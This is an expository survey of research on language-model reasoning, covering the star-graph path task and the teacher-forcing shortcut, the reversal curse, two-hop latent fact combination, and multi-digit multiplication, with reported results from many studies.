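Wording also matters in a model's own chain of thought. Park and Lei (2026), in *Where Reasoning Breaks*, studied logical connectives such as "therefore", "but" and "however". These made up about 4–7% of the tokens the models wrote, but were two to six times as common among the tokens where the models' predictions were most uncertain.

The researchers changed a single connective in a reasoning chain and checked the final answer. On a set of deduction problems, replacing the connective with a random one led 22.8% of correct chains to a wrong answer, compared with 13.0% when some other uncertain token was replaced with a random one. On a set of harder logic puzzles, changing one connective made 41.1% of correct chains wrong and corrected 16.2% of incorrect ones.

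Replacing a connective with one of the same kind, such as "but" with "however", made 21.7% of correct chains go wrong, almost as many as a random swap. A change from "therefore" to "however" could reasonably alter the outcome because it changes how two steps relate, but a same-kind swap keeps that relation, so the damage must have another source. The models may depend on exact wording, as the association argument predicts. It may also be that any change at an uncertain point leads to a different continuation, and a model that is only sometimes right will get some of those continuations wrong. Swaps that corrected a wrong chain fit better with an explanation based on logical relations, since in a small version of Gemma 3 the most successful ones replaced words like "therefore" with words that introduce an example.

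### Procedures in the training data

A more direct way to test for retrieval is to find out which training documents an answer depends on. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Retraining a model without each document in turn would take far too much computation, so they used influence functions, which estimate how much a document changed the probability of an answer. For each model, they ranked 5 million documents by influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points.

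For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%. The 5 million documents contained answers to some intermediate steps, but these had little influence. The influential documents tended to show how to do the calculation, and for every slope question, the larger model's top 100 included a document that gave the method as a formula or code. Documents that strongly influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers.

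These results call for caution. The sample was a small part of the training data, so the models could have relied on rare documents outside it, though Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also chose only tasks on which the models were already at least 80% accurate, and none of the questions involved deduction from stated rules. They do not deny that the models' reasoning can be brittle, or that models sometimes retrieve memorised answers. Still, *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) gives related evidence from an experiment that changed the training itself. Models that first trained on abstract procedural data, with no meaningful content, then learned more from ordinary text, code and mathematics.

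Ruis and colleagues' findings are strong evidence against the idea that models look up answers to reasoning questions. They are weaker evidence against approximate retrieval, because Kambhampati never claimed that models store complete answers, and his description might also fit a model that adapts learned procedures. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), he also applied the term to reasoning models. He placed them "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching, and said they probably don't learn the underlying algorithm most of the time. Two months earlier, an OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the model was "reasoning like a human would".

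Part of this disagreement is over what counts as evidence. In 2024, Kambhampati wrote that if further training on planning problems made a model better at planning, this would only turn planning into retrieval. If every success after training counts as retrieval, no test score can refute the claim. The narrower claim that models fail whenever a problem's content is unfamiliar can be tested. GPT-4-turbo's valid proofs about invented things called fums and wozzes are evidence against it.

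## Finding a path in a star-shaped graph: how the training signal hides the hard step

BERT's rule-counting shortcut did not come from next-token training. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task to test the next-token objective directly, and trained the same networks on it with different objectives.

The problems use graphs, which consist of nodes and the edges that link them. Several arms of equal length lead out from a central node and never meet again. The model receives the edges in random order, followed by the central node and the node at the end of one arm, and it must write the path between the two. A graph with two arms might look like this:

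```
17 → 52 → 8 → 31 → 90
17 → 63 → 25 → 74 → 46
```

The prompt would list the edges as "8 31 | 17 63 | 74 46 | 17 52 | 25 74 | 31 90 | 52 8 | 63 25" and then give 17 as the start and 90 as the goal. The correct answer is 17, 52, 8, 31, 90.

The easiest method is to work backwards. Only one edge leads into 90, and it comes from 31. The edge into 31 comes from 8, and the edge into 8 comes from 52, which is next to the centre. A model has to complete this search before it writes 52, because only the first step from the centre involves a choice.

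### The loss at each node

With teacher forcing, the model sees the correct path up to each node it has to predict. For the example graph, the training signal looks like this:

| Node to predict | Path shown to the model | What predicts the node | Loss if the model only copies from the edge list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 17 | Tracing the arm back from 90 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 17, 52 | The edge that starts with 52 | Near 0 |
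| 31 | 17, 52, 8 | The edge that starts with 8 | Near 0 |
| 90 | 17, 52, 8, 31 | The edge that starts with 31 | Near 0 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan drew the node numbers from 100 possible labels. A model that spread its probability evenly over them would have a loss of about 4.6 at each of these four positions, or 18.4 in total. Copying from the edge list reduces the loss at the last three positions almost to zero. It also narrows the first node to 52 or 63, which leaves a loss of 0.69 there. The model can therefore eliminate about 96% of the loss without using the goal.

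Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. The shortcut exists only because of teacher forcing. More training data would not remove it, since every new example contains the same shortcut.

The remaining loss of 0.69 is hard to reduce because the model has to chain several lookups correctly. Suppose a network could learn any of ten simple operations at each of three steps. Only one of the 1,000 possible combinations reliably leads from 90 to 52. A combination with one wrong step ends at some arbitrary node, so its loss is no lower than that of a guess, and nothing in the training signal shows that it was nearly right. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the arms.

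The later nodes could have made this search much easier to learn, one link at a time, because node 31 is one lookup away from 90 and node 8 is two. But once the model can copy these nodes from the edge list, their loss is close to zero, so they provide almost no training signal for the backward method.

### What happened when the objective changed

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer and a network of a different design, Mamba, from scratch. They also trained GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model that had already learned from ordinary text. Each model received 200,000 graphs of a single shape, and its test graphs had the same shape with new labels. The results for GPT-2 Large were:

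| Arms | Nodes in the path | Random choice of arm | Next-token training | Teacherless training | Next-token training, path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

After ordinary next-token training, the model was about as accurate as if it had picked an arm at random. Mamba and the small transformer did no better.

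Teacherless training replaces the correct earlier nodes with identical dummy tokens. The model has to predict every node from the edge list and the goal alone, so it can't use the previous correct node to find the next one. This removed the failure in three of the five graph shapes in the table. On the five-arm graphs, the model learned the later nodes first, as if working backwards from the goal. Where teacherless training failed, the models usually could not even fit the training data. The small transformer succeeded only on the easiest shape and Mamba on none, so the method is not a dependable fix. But its successes are strong evidence that the training objective caused the original failure, because the network and the graphs stayed the same.

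In the reversed version, the model is still trained on ordinary next-token prediction, but it writes the path from the goal back to the centre. Each node is then one lookup from the node before it, and GPT-2 Large solved nearly every graph. It could learn the individual lookups easily, but in the forward version it failed to learn how to chain them internally before writing anything.

A further test confirmed that the models had learned the shortcut. The researchers gave the models a randomly chosen first node, often on the wrong arm. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed the given arm to its end at least 95% of the time.

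The small transformer fails at the first step, where it has never learned the right method. When the researchers supplied the correct first node, it completed even 40-node paths almost perfectly, so this failure is different from the build-up of small errors over a long answer.

### Why the first node is so hard

Removing the later nodes from the training target also removes the shortcut, but it doesn't help the model learn the first node. GPT-2 Large still scored 50.2% on two-arm graphs when Bachmann and Nagarajan trained it to predict only the first node. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, found the same with smaller transformers. The shortcut therefore hurts learning by making the later nodes useless as training signal, rather than by interfering directly with learning the first node. The first node is too hard to learn without that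 signal.

Frydenlund then varied how the prompt presented the graph to find out why the goal alone is not enough. He kept teacher forcing, gave each model two million examples, and repeated every experiment 11 times. When he shuffled all the edges, no run succeeded, whether the goal came before or after the graph. When he kept each arm's edges together and in order, every run succeeded if the goal came first. If the goal came last, all runs succeeded with two arms, but 36% did with three and 9% with four or five.

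He concludes that part of the difficulty comes from how the task represents the graph. The models process text from left to right, so a model that reads the goal last must process the whole graph before it knows which arm matters. His results also show that teacher forcing does not always prevent a model from learning the first node. But they challenge Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation less, because keeping the arms intact makes the problem much easier. The first node is then always the same number of places before the end node in the list, so the model can find it with a single lookup instead of following the whole chain.

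*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a more direct test. It changes the graph to a binary tree in which the earlier nodes of the correct path do not reveal the next one, so the shortcut no longer works. Models trained on next-token prediction then began to plan. Training them to predict several tokens at once still worked better, so the shortcut may not be the only disadvantage of predicting one token at a time.

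### How deep a plan training can find

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured the longest chain that models can learn when the only training signal is the correct first node. The paper defines depth as the number of nodes in each arm beyond the centre, so the example graph above has a depth of 4. Each model trained at only one depth and had to answer without writing any steps.

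A transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million parameters learned the task at depth 3 but failed at depth 4, and adding layers did not help. This fits the earlier failures, since Bachmann and Nagarajan's shortest arms had a depth of 4. Much larger models that had already trained on ordinary text did only somewhat better, with GPT-4o and the openly available Qwen3-32B reaching depth 5 after further training on the task. Size helped more with the number of arms. Qwen2.5-7B solved ten-arm graphs at depth 3, which the small transformer could not, but it also failed at depth 4.

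OpenAI did not offer further training for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, so Xu and colleagues gave it worked examples in the prompt and turned its reasoning off. It reached depth 7. The standard for passing was lenient, because a model passed a depth if it did detectably better than chance with any of five numbers of arms. But the figure may be too low, since further training usually took the other models at least as deep as examples did. There seems to be no published test of this kind on newer models.

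The models could handle deeper graphs than they could learn from directly. Models trained on graphs of depth 5 or less did better than chance up to depth 8, although training directly at depths 6, 7 and 8 produced only guesses. Their errors on deeper graphs suggest that their method stopped too early. In the most extreme case, 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors named a node on the correct arm, but farther out than the first node.

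Models learn to search much further ahead when their training includes easier examples. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Saparov and colleagues (2025) in which small transformers trained on a mixture of shallow and deep problems learned to look at least 15 steps ahead in a single forward pass. Each extra step repeats the same lookup, so a model that has learned a short chain can extend it. Writing out the steps helps even more. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write the backward search before answering, the models solved graphs of depth 20, the greatest depth tested, after only 20 training updates.

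### When the graph is in the weights

The most surprising counterexample comes from Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026). In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, they stored the graph in the network's parameters (its weights) instead of the prompt. Each experiment used a single enormous star graph. Some training examples were pairs of neighbouring nodes, which together covered every edge in both directions. Others gave the node at the end of an arm and asked for the whole path from the centre. The researchers trained the model on these paths for 75% of the arms and tested it on the rest.

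Next-token training succeeded on graphs with up to 50,000 nodes and on path lengths of 6 to 10. Accuracy was perfect on some graphs and far above chance on the others. Chance was 1 in 10,000 on the largest graphs. Training also succeeded when the researchers trained the model only on the first node of each path, which should have been almost impossible according to the argument about chained lookups.

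The explanation lies in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the network. As the model learned the edges, the embeddings of nodes on the same arm became more alike. The embedding of an arm's first node therefore ended up close to that of its end node, so the model could find the first node with one comparison instead of a long chain of lookups. This happened even in models trained only on neighbouring pairs, without any complete paths. When the researchers froze the embeddings to stop them from moving closer together, the models failed.

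It is not clear why training produces this arrangement. A simple table of neighbours would fit the same data, and in small graphs the network learns one much faster, sometimes within two training steps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several obvious explanations, including limited memory, and none accounted for the result.

This is strong evidence against the general claim that a next-token objective can teach only local connections. It is weaker evidence of multi-step inference, because the embeddings remove the need for most of the steps. The embeddings also depend on the same nodes appearing repeatedly during training, which doesn't happen when a prompt contains a new graph. In the same study, next-token training still failed when the graph was in the prompt. Logic problems that state their own facts and rules are more like graphs given in the prompt.

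### Training that looks ahead

Several methods try to give a model more information about later tokens during training. The one in *Looking beyond the next token* changes only the training data and keeps the same network and next-token training with teacher forcing. In some examples, it inserts a later part of the path before the first node, between special markers. For the example graph, the model might see "8, 31" between the markers and then the full path.

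On graphs with five-node paths and 2, 5 or 20 arms, accuracy rose to 100%, from 50%, 20% and 5% respectively with ordinary training. The models didn't need to write the inserted part at test time. With two arms and ten-node paths, they stayed close to chance when they answered directly, but one version reached 91% when it first wrote its own intermediate goal. These results narrow down the cause of the original failure, because next-token prediction failed on paths written in one particular order but succeeded when the data presented some of the same information earlier.

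Other methods change the training objective. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trains a model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they will appear. On graphs with five arms and a path length of five, this was the only method tested to reach perfect accuracy. Predicting several tokens at once failed. Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) points out that some researchers generated new graphs for every batch, which is easier than learning from Bachmann and Nagarajan's fixed set of 200,000.

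*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) tested look-ahead training on other puzzles. Before writing certain tokens, the model feeds its internal state back into itself several times, and training compares the resulting states with the next several correct tokens. In a Sudoku, for example, a cell might seem to allow either 1 or 3 until looking ahead shows that a later cell in the same row must be 3.

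| | Next-token training | Extra "pause" tokens | Look-ahead training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA (logic questions) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The pause tokens give the model more computation without training it to predict further ahead. They account for about half of the improvement on small Sudokus and none of it on large ones. The comparison does not show that the look-ahead objective produced the rest, because feeding the internal state back also lets the model do more steps in sequence, which could help by itself. Pause tokens do not allow these extra steps.

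### From star graphs to ordinary text

Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that they did not test very large models and that it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. They suspect, but did not test, that it affects story-writing, because an author may need to decide on a secret in a character's past before writing the conflict that it later explains. In their test of three-digit addition, a small transformer learned from fewer examples with teacherless training than with ordinary training. Ordinary training was only slower there, a much milder problem than its complete failure on star graphs.

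Ordinary text differs from the star-graph data in ways that should make planning easier to learn. It contains short problems as well as long ones, and Saparov and colleagues' results suggest that this mixture matters a great deal. Many texts also show the working before the answer. Partial progress often helps predict the next word in ordinary text, whereas in a star graph an almost complete search gives no better prediction than a guess.

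But some ordinary text does put the hard step first. A textbook proof that x² approaches 9 as x approaches 3 may begin by setting δ, the permitted distance between x and 3, to the smaller of 1 and ε/7. The author found the 7 by working backwards from the inequality at the end, but the reader sees it before any of that algebra. A model learning from this proof can predict many of the later lines from the δ already given, much as it can copy the later nodes of a path, but predicting the 7 requires doing the algebra first.

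The star graph therefore shows that next-token training can fail to teach a method that the network is able to learn, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. The risk should be greatest when a text gives a result before the work that led to it and the model has to answer immediately. A model that can write out its work before answering can avoid this by doing the algebra before choosing δ, just as GPT-2 Large could find the path once it was allowed to start from the goal.

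## Facts stored in the weights: reversed and two-step questions

When Noroozizadeh and colleagues stored a star graph in a network's weights, their training data listed every edge in both directions, but ordinary text often states a fact in only one. Someone who reads "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" learns both what Barrington directed and who directed that work, since "A is B" and "B is A" express the same fact. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model can learn to say what Barrington directed and still be unable to say who directed *A Journey Through Time*.

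### Invented people and real parents

Barrington does not exist. Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent people and descriptions so that no model could have read about them before. For 30 facts, every training sentence gave the name first, and for another 30 it gave the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The researchers trained GPT-3 further on these sentences and then asked about the facts in new wordings:

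| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

A score of zero could hide partial learning, so the researchers also checked how much probability the models gave the correct name after reading the description. In 12 training runs with four sizes of GPT-3, this probability was not detectably higher than that of a random name. The training data also included 30 facts in both orders to teach the models that such statements are reversible, but this didn't help, and neither did a larger dataset.

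The same kind of model can answer reversed questions when the fact is in the prompt. Given the statement, the reversed question and three worked examples, GPT-3 scored 100% in both directions at every size except the smallest, which scored 96.7% in one direction. This test is easy because the model can copy the name from the line above, but it shows that the failure comes from what training stores in the weights.

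To look for the same effect in real facts, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It could name a parent 79% of the time. When asked for the child of each of these parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. This evidence is weaker, because GPT-4's training text is secret and the pairs came from questions it had already answered in one direction. OpenAI may also have trained it not to reveal personal information. But Llama 1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

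People also find it harder to recall sequences backward, such as the alphabet. Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as stark as a drop in accuracy from 96.7% to 0.1%.

### Why the reverse link doesn't form

In the sentence about Barrington, her name is already in the context when the model predicts the title, so training strengthens the link from the name to the title. The name itself has no text before it, so training to predict it can only make it more probable as the start of a sentence. The model never has to predict the name from the title. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training may add information about the title to the network's representation of Barrington, while nothing in the next-token loss requires the opposite change. This differs from the star graph, where training did require the relevant predictions but teacher forcing gave the model an easier way to make them.

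A model could in principle answer the reversed question using only the forward link. But it would have to search all the names it knows for the one that leads to *A Journey Through Time*, which is a lot to do in a single forward pass.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved that the reverse link fails to form in a simplified transformer with one layer. The model learns only facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob", for at least two couples. It gives every possible answer a score s, and the margin is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. After training, the margins for the reversed question about Bob's wife are:

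s(Alice | Bob, wife) − s(a | Bob, wife) = 0, for every other wife a

The model is therefore no more likely to answer "Alice" than any other wife's name, which matches the finding that GPT-3 was no more likely to give the correct name than a random one. The proof assumes that the layer always attends equally to the person and the relation, that "wife" is the exact opposite of "husband" in the network's representation, and that the training problem has a single best solution. Real models are far more complicated, so the theorem explains how the failure can arise but doesn't prove that it is inevitable.

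Berglund and colleagues' results leave another possible cause open. A model might fail to get from "A is the father of B" to "B is the son of A" because it hasn't learned that "father" and "son" are inverses. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this from the effect of order by training small models from scratch on invented families. For some families, the training text said that A was the father of B but never that B was the son of A. The question "Who is the son of A?" then uses the inverse relation but keeps A before B. Under good training conditions, the models answered over 95% of such questions correctly. Accuracy dropped sharply when the order changed as well.

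The models could also learn to apply inverse relations to new names in a prompt. After training on 2,000 families they almost always failed at this, but after 10,000 they completed 95% of the sentences correctly. Together, these results are strong evidence that order causes the reversal failure, at least for models that have seen enough examples of both relations.

### Training in both directions

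The most obvious remedy is to include both orders in the training data, and Zhu and colleagues found that it helps. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, did this automatically by using every training text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names and other chosen phrases kept intact. With the same amount of computation as ordinary training, this gave far better results on reversed questions. They argue that collecting more text won't solve the problem, because a large share of facts are rare even on the whole internet.

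Masked diffusion models are instead trained to fill in words hidden anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. Sometimes the name is hidden, so the model has to predict "Daphne Barrington" from the title. The diffusion model that Zhu and colleagues tested did not show the reversal failure.

Ma and colleagues' remedy is to add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge, to the training data. These sentences contain no new information about who is married to whom. In the simplified transformer, they proved that adding them makes the margin for the reversed question positive. In a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters, accuracy on real reversed questions rose from near zero to about 50%.

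A much reduced example with one couple shows how this can work. Each number is the strength of a link from an input to an output:

| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Output: Alice | 1 | x |
| Output: Bob | 1 | 1 |

"Alice's husband is Bob" sets the link from Alice to Bob, and the identity sentences set the links from each person to themselves. No training sentence sets x, the link from Bob to Alice. Among the solutions that fit the data, training in Ma and colleagues' model favours those with a small nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size that tends to be lower when its rows are similar. The norm of the matrix of links is about 2.24 when x is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x is 1, so training favours the reverse link. Without the identity sentences, the links from each person to themselves would be 0 and the norm would be 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x is 0, so the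 reverse link would not form.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) argues that the models behind these successes may store "A is B" and "B is A" as two separate facts rather than one. The researchers trained two models to fill in hidden words, using data that included Berglund and colleagues' invented people. BERT, which reads in both directions, answered 86.4% of the reversed questions correctly. A left-to-right version of Gemma 3, trained to restore a sentence after seeing it with gaps, answered 45.0%. When the researchers never hid the name during training, both models scored 0%.

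They then compared the models' internal activity for a fact and its reverse. In Gemma, a simple classifier could not tell a fact paired with its reverse from a fact paired with an unrelated one. In BERT, the reverse looked much like any other fact about the same person. This suggests that the models store a fact and its reverse separately, although the classifier could detect only linear patterns and might have missed a more complicated connection.

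If they are right, hiding words corrects the answers without teaching the model that one statement follows from the other. The identity bridge is harder to explain this way because its training data contain no second fact to store. The model is trained to predict "Alice" from her own name, never from Bob's. Coda-Forno and colleagues did not test the identity bridge.

### Facts that models hold but can't retrieve

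Recent models do much better on reversed questions about real facts than GPT-3 did on invented ones. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they first showed it the article up to the point where the fact appears, then asked it to complete the statement or answer a question about the fact. They then asked four questions about each fact without the article, two in the original order and two in reverse. For example, the models had to say where Oasis played their first gig and, in reverse, which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

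GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them without written reasoning and 11–12% with it. These figures depend on a strict definition of recall, under which a model had to answer each of the four questions correctly more than half the time. A fact it could recall in only one direction therefore counted as a failure.

GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the original order and 74% when it was reversed. Written reasoning reduced this gap from 9 percentage points to 2. A fact's popularity made a bigger difference. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most popular pages and 94.5% from the least popular, but it recalled 84.6% of the former and 63.3% of the latter.

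On multiple-choice questions, the reversed order was no harder than the original. In Google Research's account of the work, *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (August 2026), Calderon and Yona conclude that "the reversal curse is a recall problem", because the models recognise an answer they can't produce. But when "Oasis" is one of the options, a model can use the forward link from the band to the club, as it did in training. Recognising the answer therefore doesn't prove that the model has stored a link from the club to the band.

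A model that writes out its reasoning could use the forward link similarly, by listing candidate bands and checking each one. Calderon and colleagues think written reasoning mainly makes stored facts easier to recall. By writing out their reasoning, models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and a much smaller share of those they hadn't stored.

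### Two facts in one forward pass

A model can also know two facts and fail to combine them. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", it has to find John Lennon first and then Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, the answer to the first step and the subject of the second. The failure occurs when the model has to answer without first writing down Lennon's name. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier studies in which networks often found the bridge entity but did not use it in higher layers.

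One possible reason is that a network's layers run in a fixed order. If the network looks up the performer in layer 20 but stores facts about Lennon's marriage in layer 10, it finds Lennon too late to use them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that facts spread evenly over the layers would still be in a usable order about half the time, but the results of their experiments were much worse than that.

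Researchers invented pairs of facts, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and trained four models on them, including GPT-4o. For 450 of the 693 pairs, the training data also included the two-step question and its answer. For the other 243, all four models could recall the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they scored no better than chance when they answered directly. Storing the first fact of each pair in the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second in higher layers did not help.

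Llama scored above chance on other versions of the test, in which the two facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It also had some success when one fact was invented and the other was real. For example, after learning that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of her favourite language. Average accuracy on such questions was about 20%, although Llama could recall the second fact only about 65% of the time. No earlier text could have linked an invented person to the answer, so the correct answers are clear evidence that the model combined two facts internally.

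Balesni and colleagues suggest that the models store the bridge entity in a form that works as output but not as input for the second step. Shi (2026, *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*) tested a similar idea by changing facts in three openly available models. In the paper's example, a person becomes a citizen of Japan, and the model must name the head of state of her country of citizenship. After ordinary training on the changed facts, the models could state them 97–100% of the time but answered only about 30% of the two-step questions, compared with 51–54% of the corresponding questions about their original facts. In 25–56% of the errors, the models gave the bridge entity itself, such as "Japan" instead of a head of state.

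Shi then looked at the model's internal activity where the question mentions the person's country. In the layers that the second step relies on, this activity was no closer to the new country than before training. When Shi replaced it with the activity the model has when it reads the new country's name, accuracy on fill-in questions rose from 21–28% to 54–55% in Qwen2.5-7B, so the second step was already working.

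Shi also added a term to the training loss that rewards this kind of internal activity, without adding any two-step questions to the training data. Qwen2.5-7B then answered 71% of the two-step questions correctly, compared with 30% after ordinary training. Because the network was the same, this is strong evidence that much of the failure came from the ordinary training signal, which only requires the model to output the right word, such as "Japan". The result applies to facts added after the original training, which these models combine less well than facts learned during it.

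### How many steps recent models can combine

Tests with real facts can overstate a model's ability to answer two-step questions. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model may combine two facts, that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. But it may also answer correctly because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" appeared together in many training texts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) therefore excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

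Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, reduced the risk by combining unrelated facts. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. The models had to answer immediately:

| | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
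| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four steps, every model was at or near chance. Newer models were also not always better, since Opus 4 did better than Opus 4.5. The Gemini results are less certain because Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt rejected any answer that came with visible reasoning, but there is a small chance that some of the remaining answers used hidden reasoning.

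The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. Without this filler, Gemini scored 46% on two-step questions and 18% on three-step questions. Like the pause tokens in the Sudoku tests, the filler doesn't let the model perform more steps in sequence, so a lack of depth can't explain the errors that the filler removed.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) also found that, in a simple test about birth years, models began to do better than guessing on two-step questions only in the largest training runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Even these models lost most of that advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

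*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) compared how well recent open models combine facts from memory with how well they combine facts stated in the prompt, with reasoning switched off. The questions chained together facts from Wikidata, an online database, and the researchers kept only chains whose individual facts the model knew. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models combined two facts from memory 37–64% of the time, and four or more at most 12% of the time. When the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 similar chains, the models answered every two-step question correctly. But they made errors on longer chains here too, and Kimi's accuracy fell from 99% at three steps to 58% at five and 29% at six.

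## Multi-digit multiplication: partial methods instead of the algorithm

Naming the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" takes one intermediate result. Multiplying even two-digit numbers takes several, and they have to be combined. For 47 × 86, the partial products are 7 × 6 = 42, then 4 × 6 = 24 tens and 7 × 8 = 56 tens (80 tens together), and 4 × 8 = 32 hundreds. The answer is 42 + 800 + 3,200 = 4,042. Working column by column from the right gives the same result:

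| Column | Products | Carried in | Total | Digit written | Carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 24 + 56 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Thousands | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The last digit of the answer depends only on the 7 and the 6. The tens digit depends on all four digits being multiplied, through two products and a carry from a third. The middle digits get harder to compute as the numbers get longer. When both numbers have four digits, the fourth digit from the right depends on 10 of the 16 partial products, four in its own column and six that can affect it through carries.

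In general, let aᵢ and bⱼ be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0. The total in column k is

tₖ = rₖ₋₁ + Σ aᵢbⱼ, summed over all i + j = k

where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the previous column. The digit written is the remainder when tₖ is divided by 10, and the new carry is the rest, divided by 10.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, represent calculations like this as a computation graph. Each node holds a value, and arrows lead to it from the values used to calculate it. One path for 47 × 86 runs from 7 and 6 to 42, then to the carry of 4, the total of 84, the carry of 8 and the total of 40. The graph shows how many steps depend on one another, and it lets researchers check each step a model writes. Bare multiplication suits this analysis better than word problems, which mix arithmetic with language and planning, as *Multiplication in Multimodal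 LLMs* (2026) points out.

### Longer numbers in 2023

Dziri and colleagues ran their tests in the first half of 2023, before the first reasoning models. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 55% of the time. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers approached five digits. Worked examples with every step written out raised GPT-4's scores, but those scores also fell as the numbers got longer.

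To test whether the models had seen too few examples of multiplication, the researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million products of small numbers. It was almost perfect on new products of the sizes it had been trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. The pattern was the same when they trained it on written steps, and when they continued training long after accuracy had levelled off, at a cost of $50,000. They also trained the older GPT-2 XL from scratch on 90 million products of numbers with up to four digits, using one token per digit. It failed even on three-digit numbers, so tokens that combine several digits can't be the only cause of the errors.

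Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models match fragments of calculations from their training data instead of applying the rules of multiplication. Their main evidence is that the steps behind correct answers appeared in that data much more often than the steps behind wrong answers. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they searched for the steps the models had written, and a mistaken step can't match training data that contains only correct ones. Some of the difference would therefore appear no matter how the models worked.

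When a model trained on written steps multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a larger size than it had practised, 82.3% of its correct answers came after at least one mistake in the steps. This is harder to explain if the model followed the algorithm. The researchers suspect that it had memorised some products before the training on written steps. It may also have worked out parts of the answer internally, much as GPT-4 decoded words correctly after writing wrong letters.

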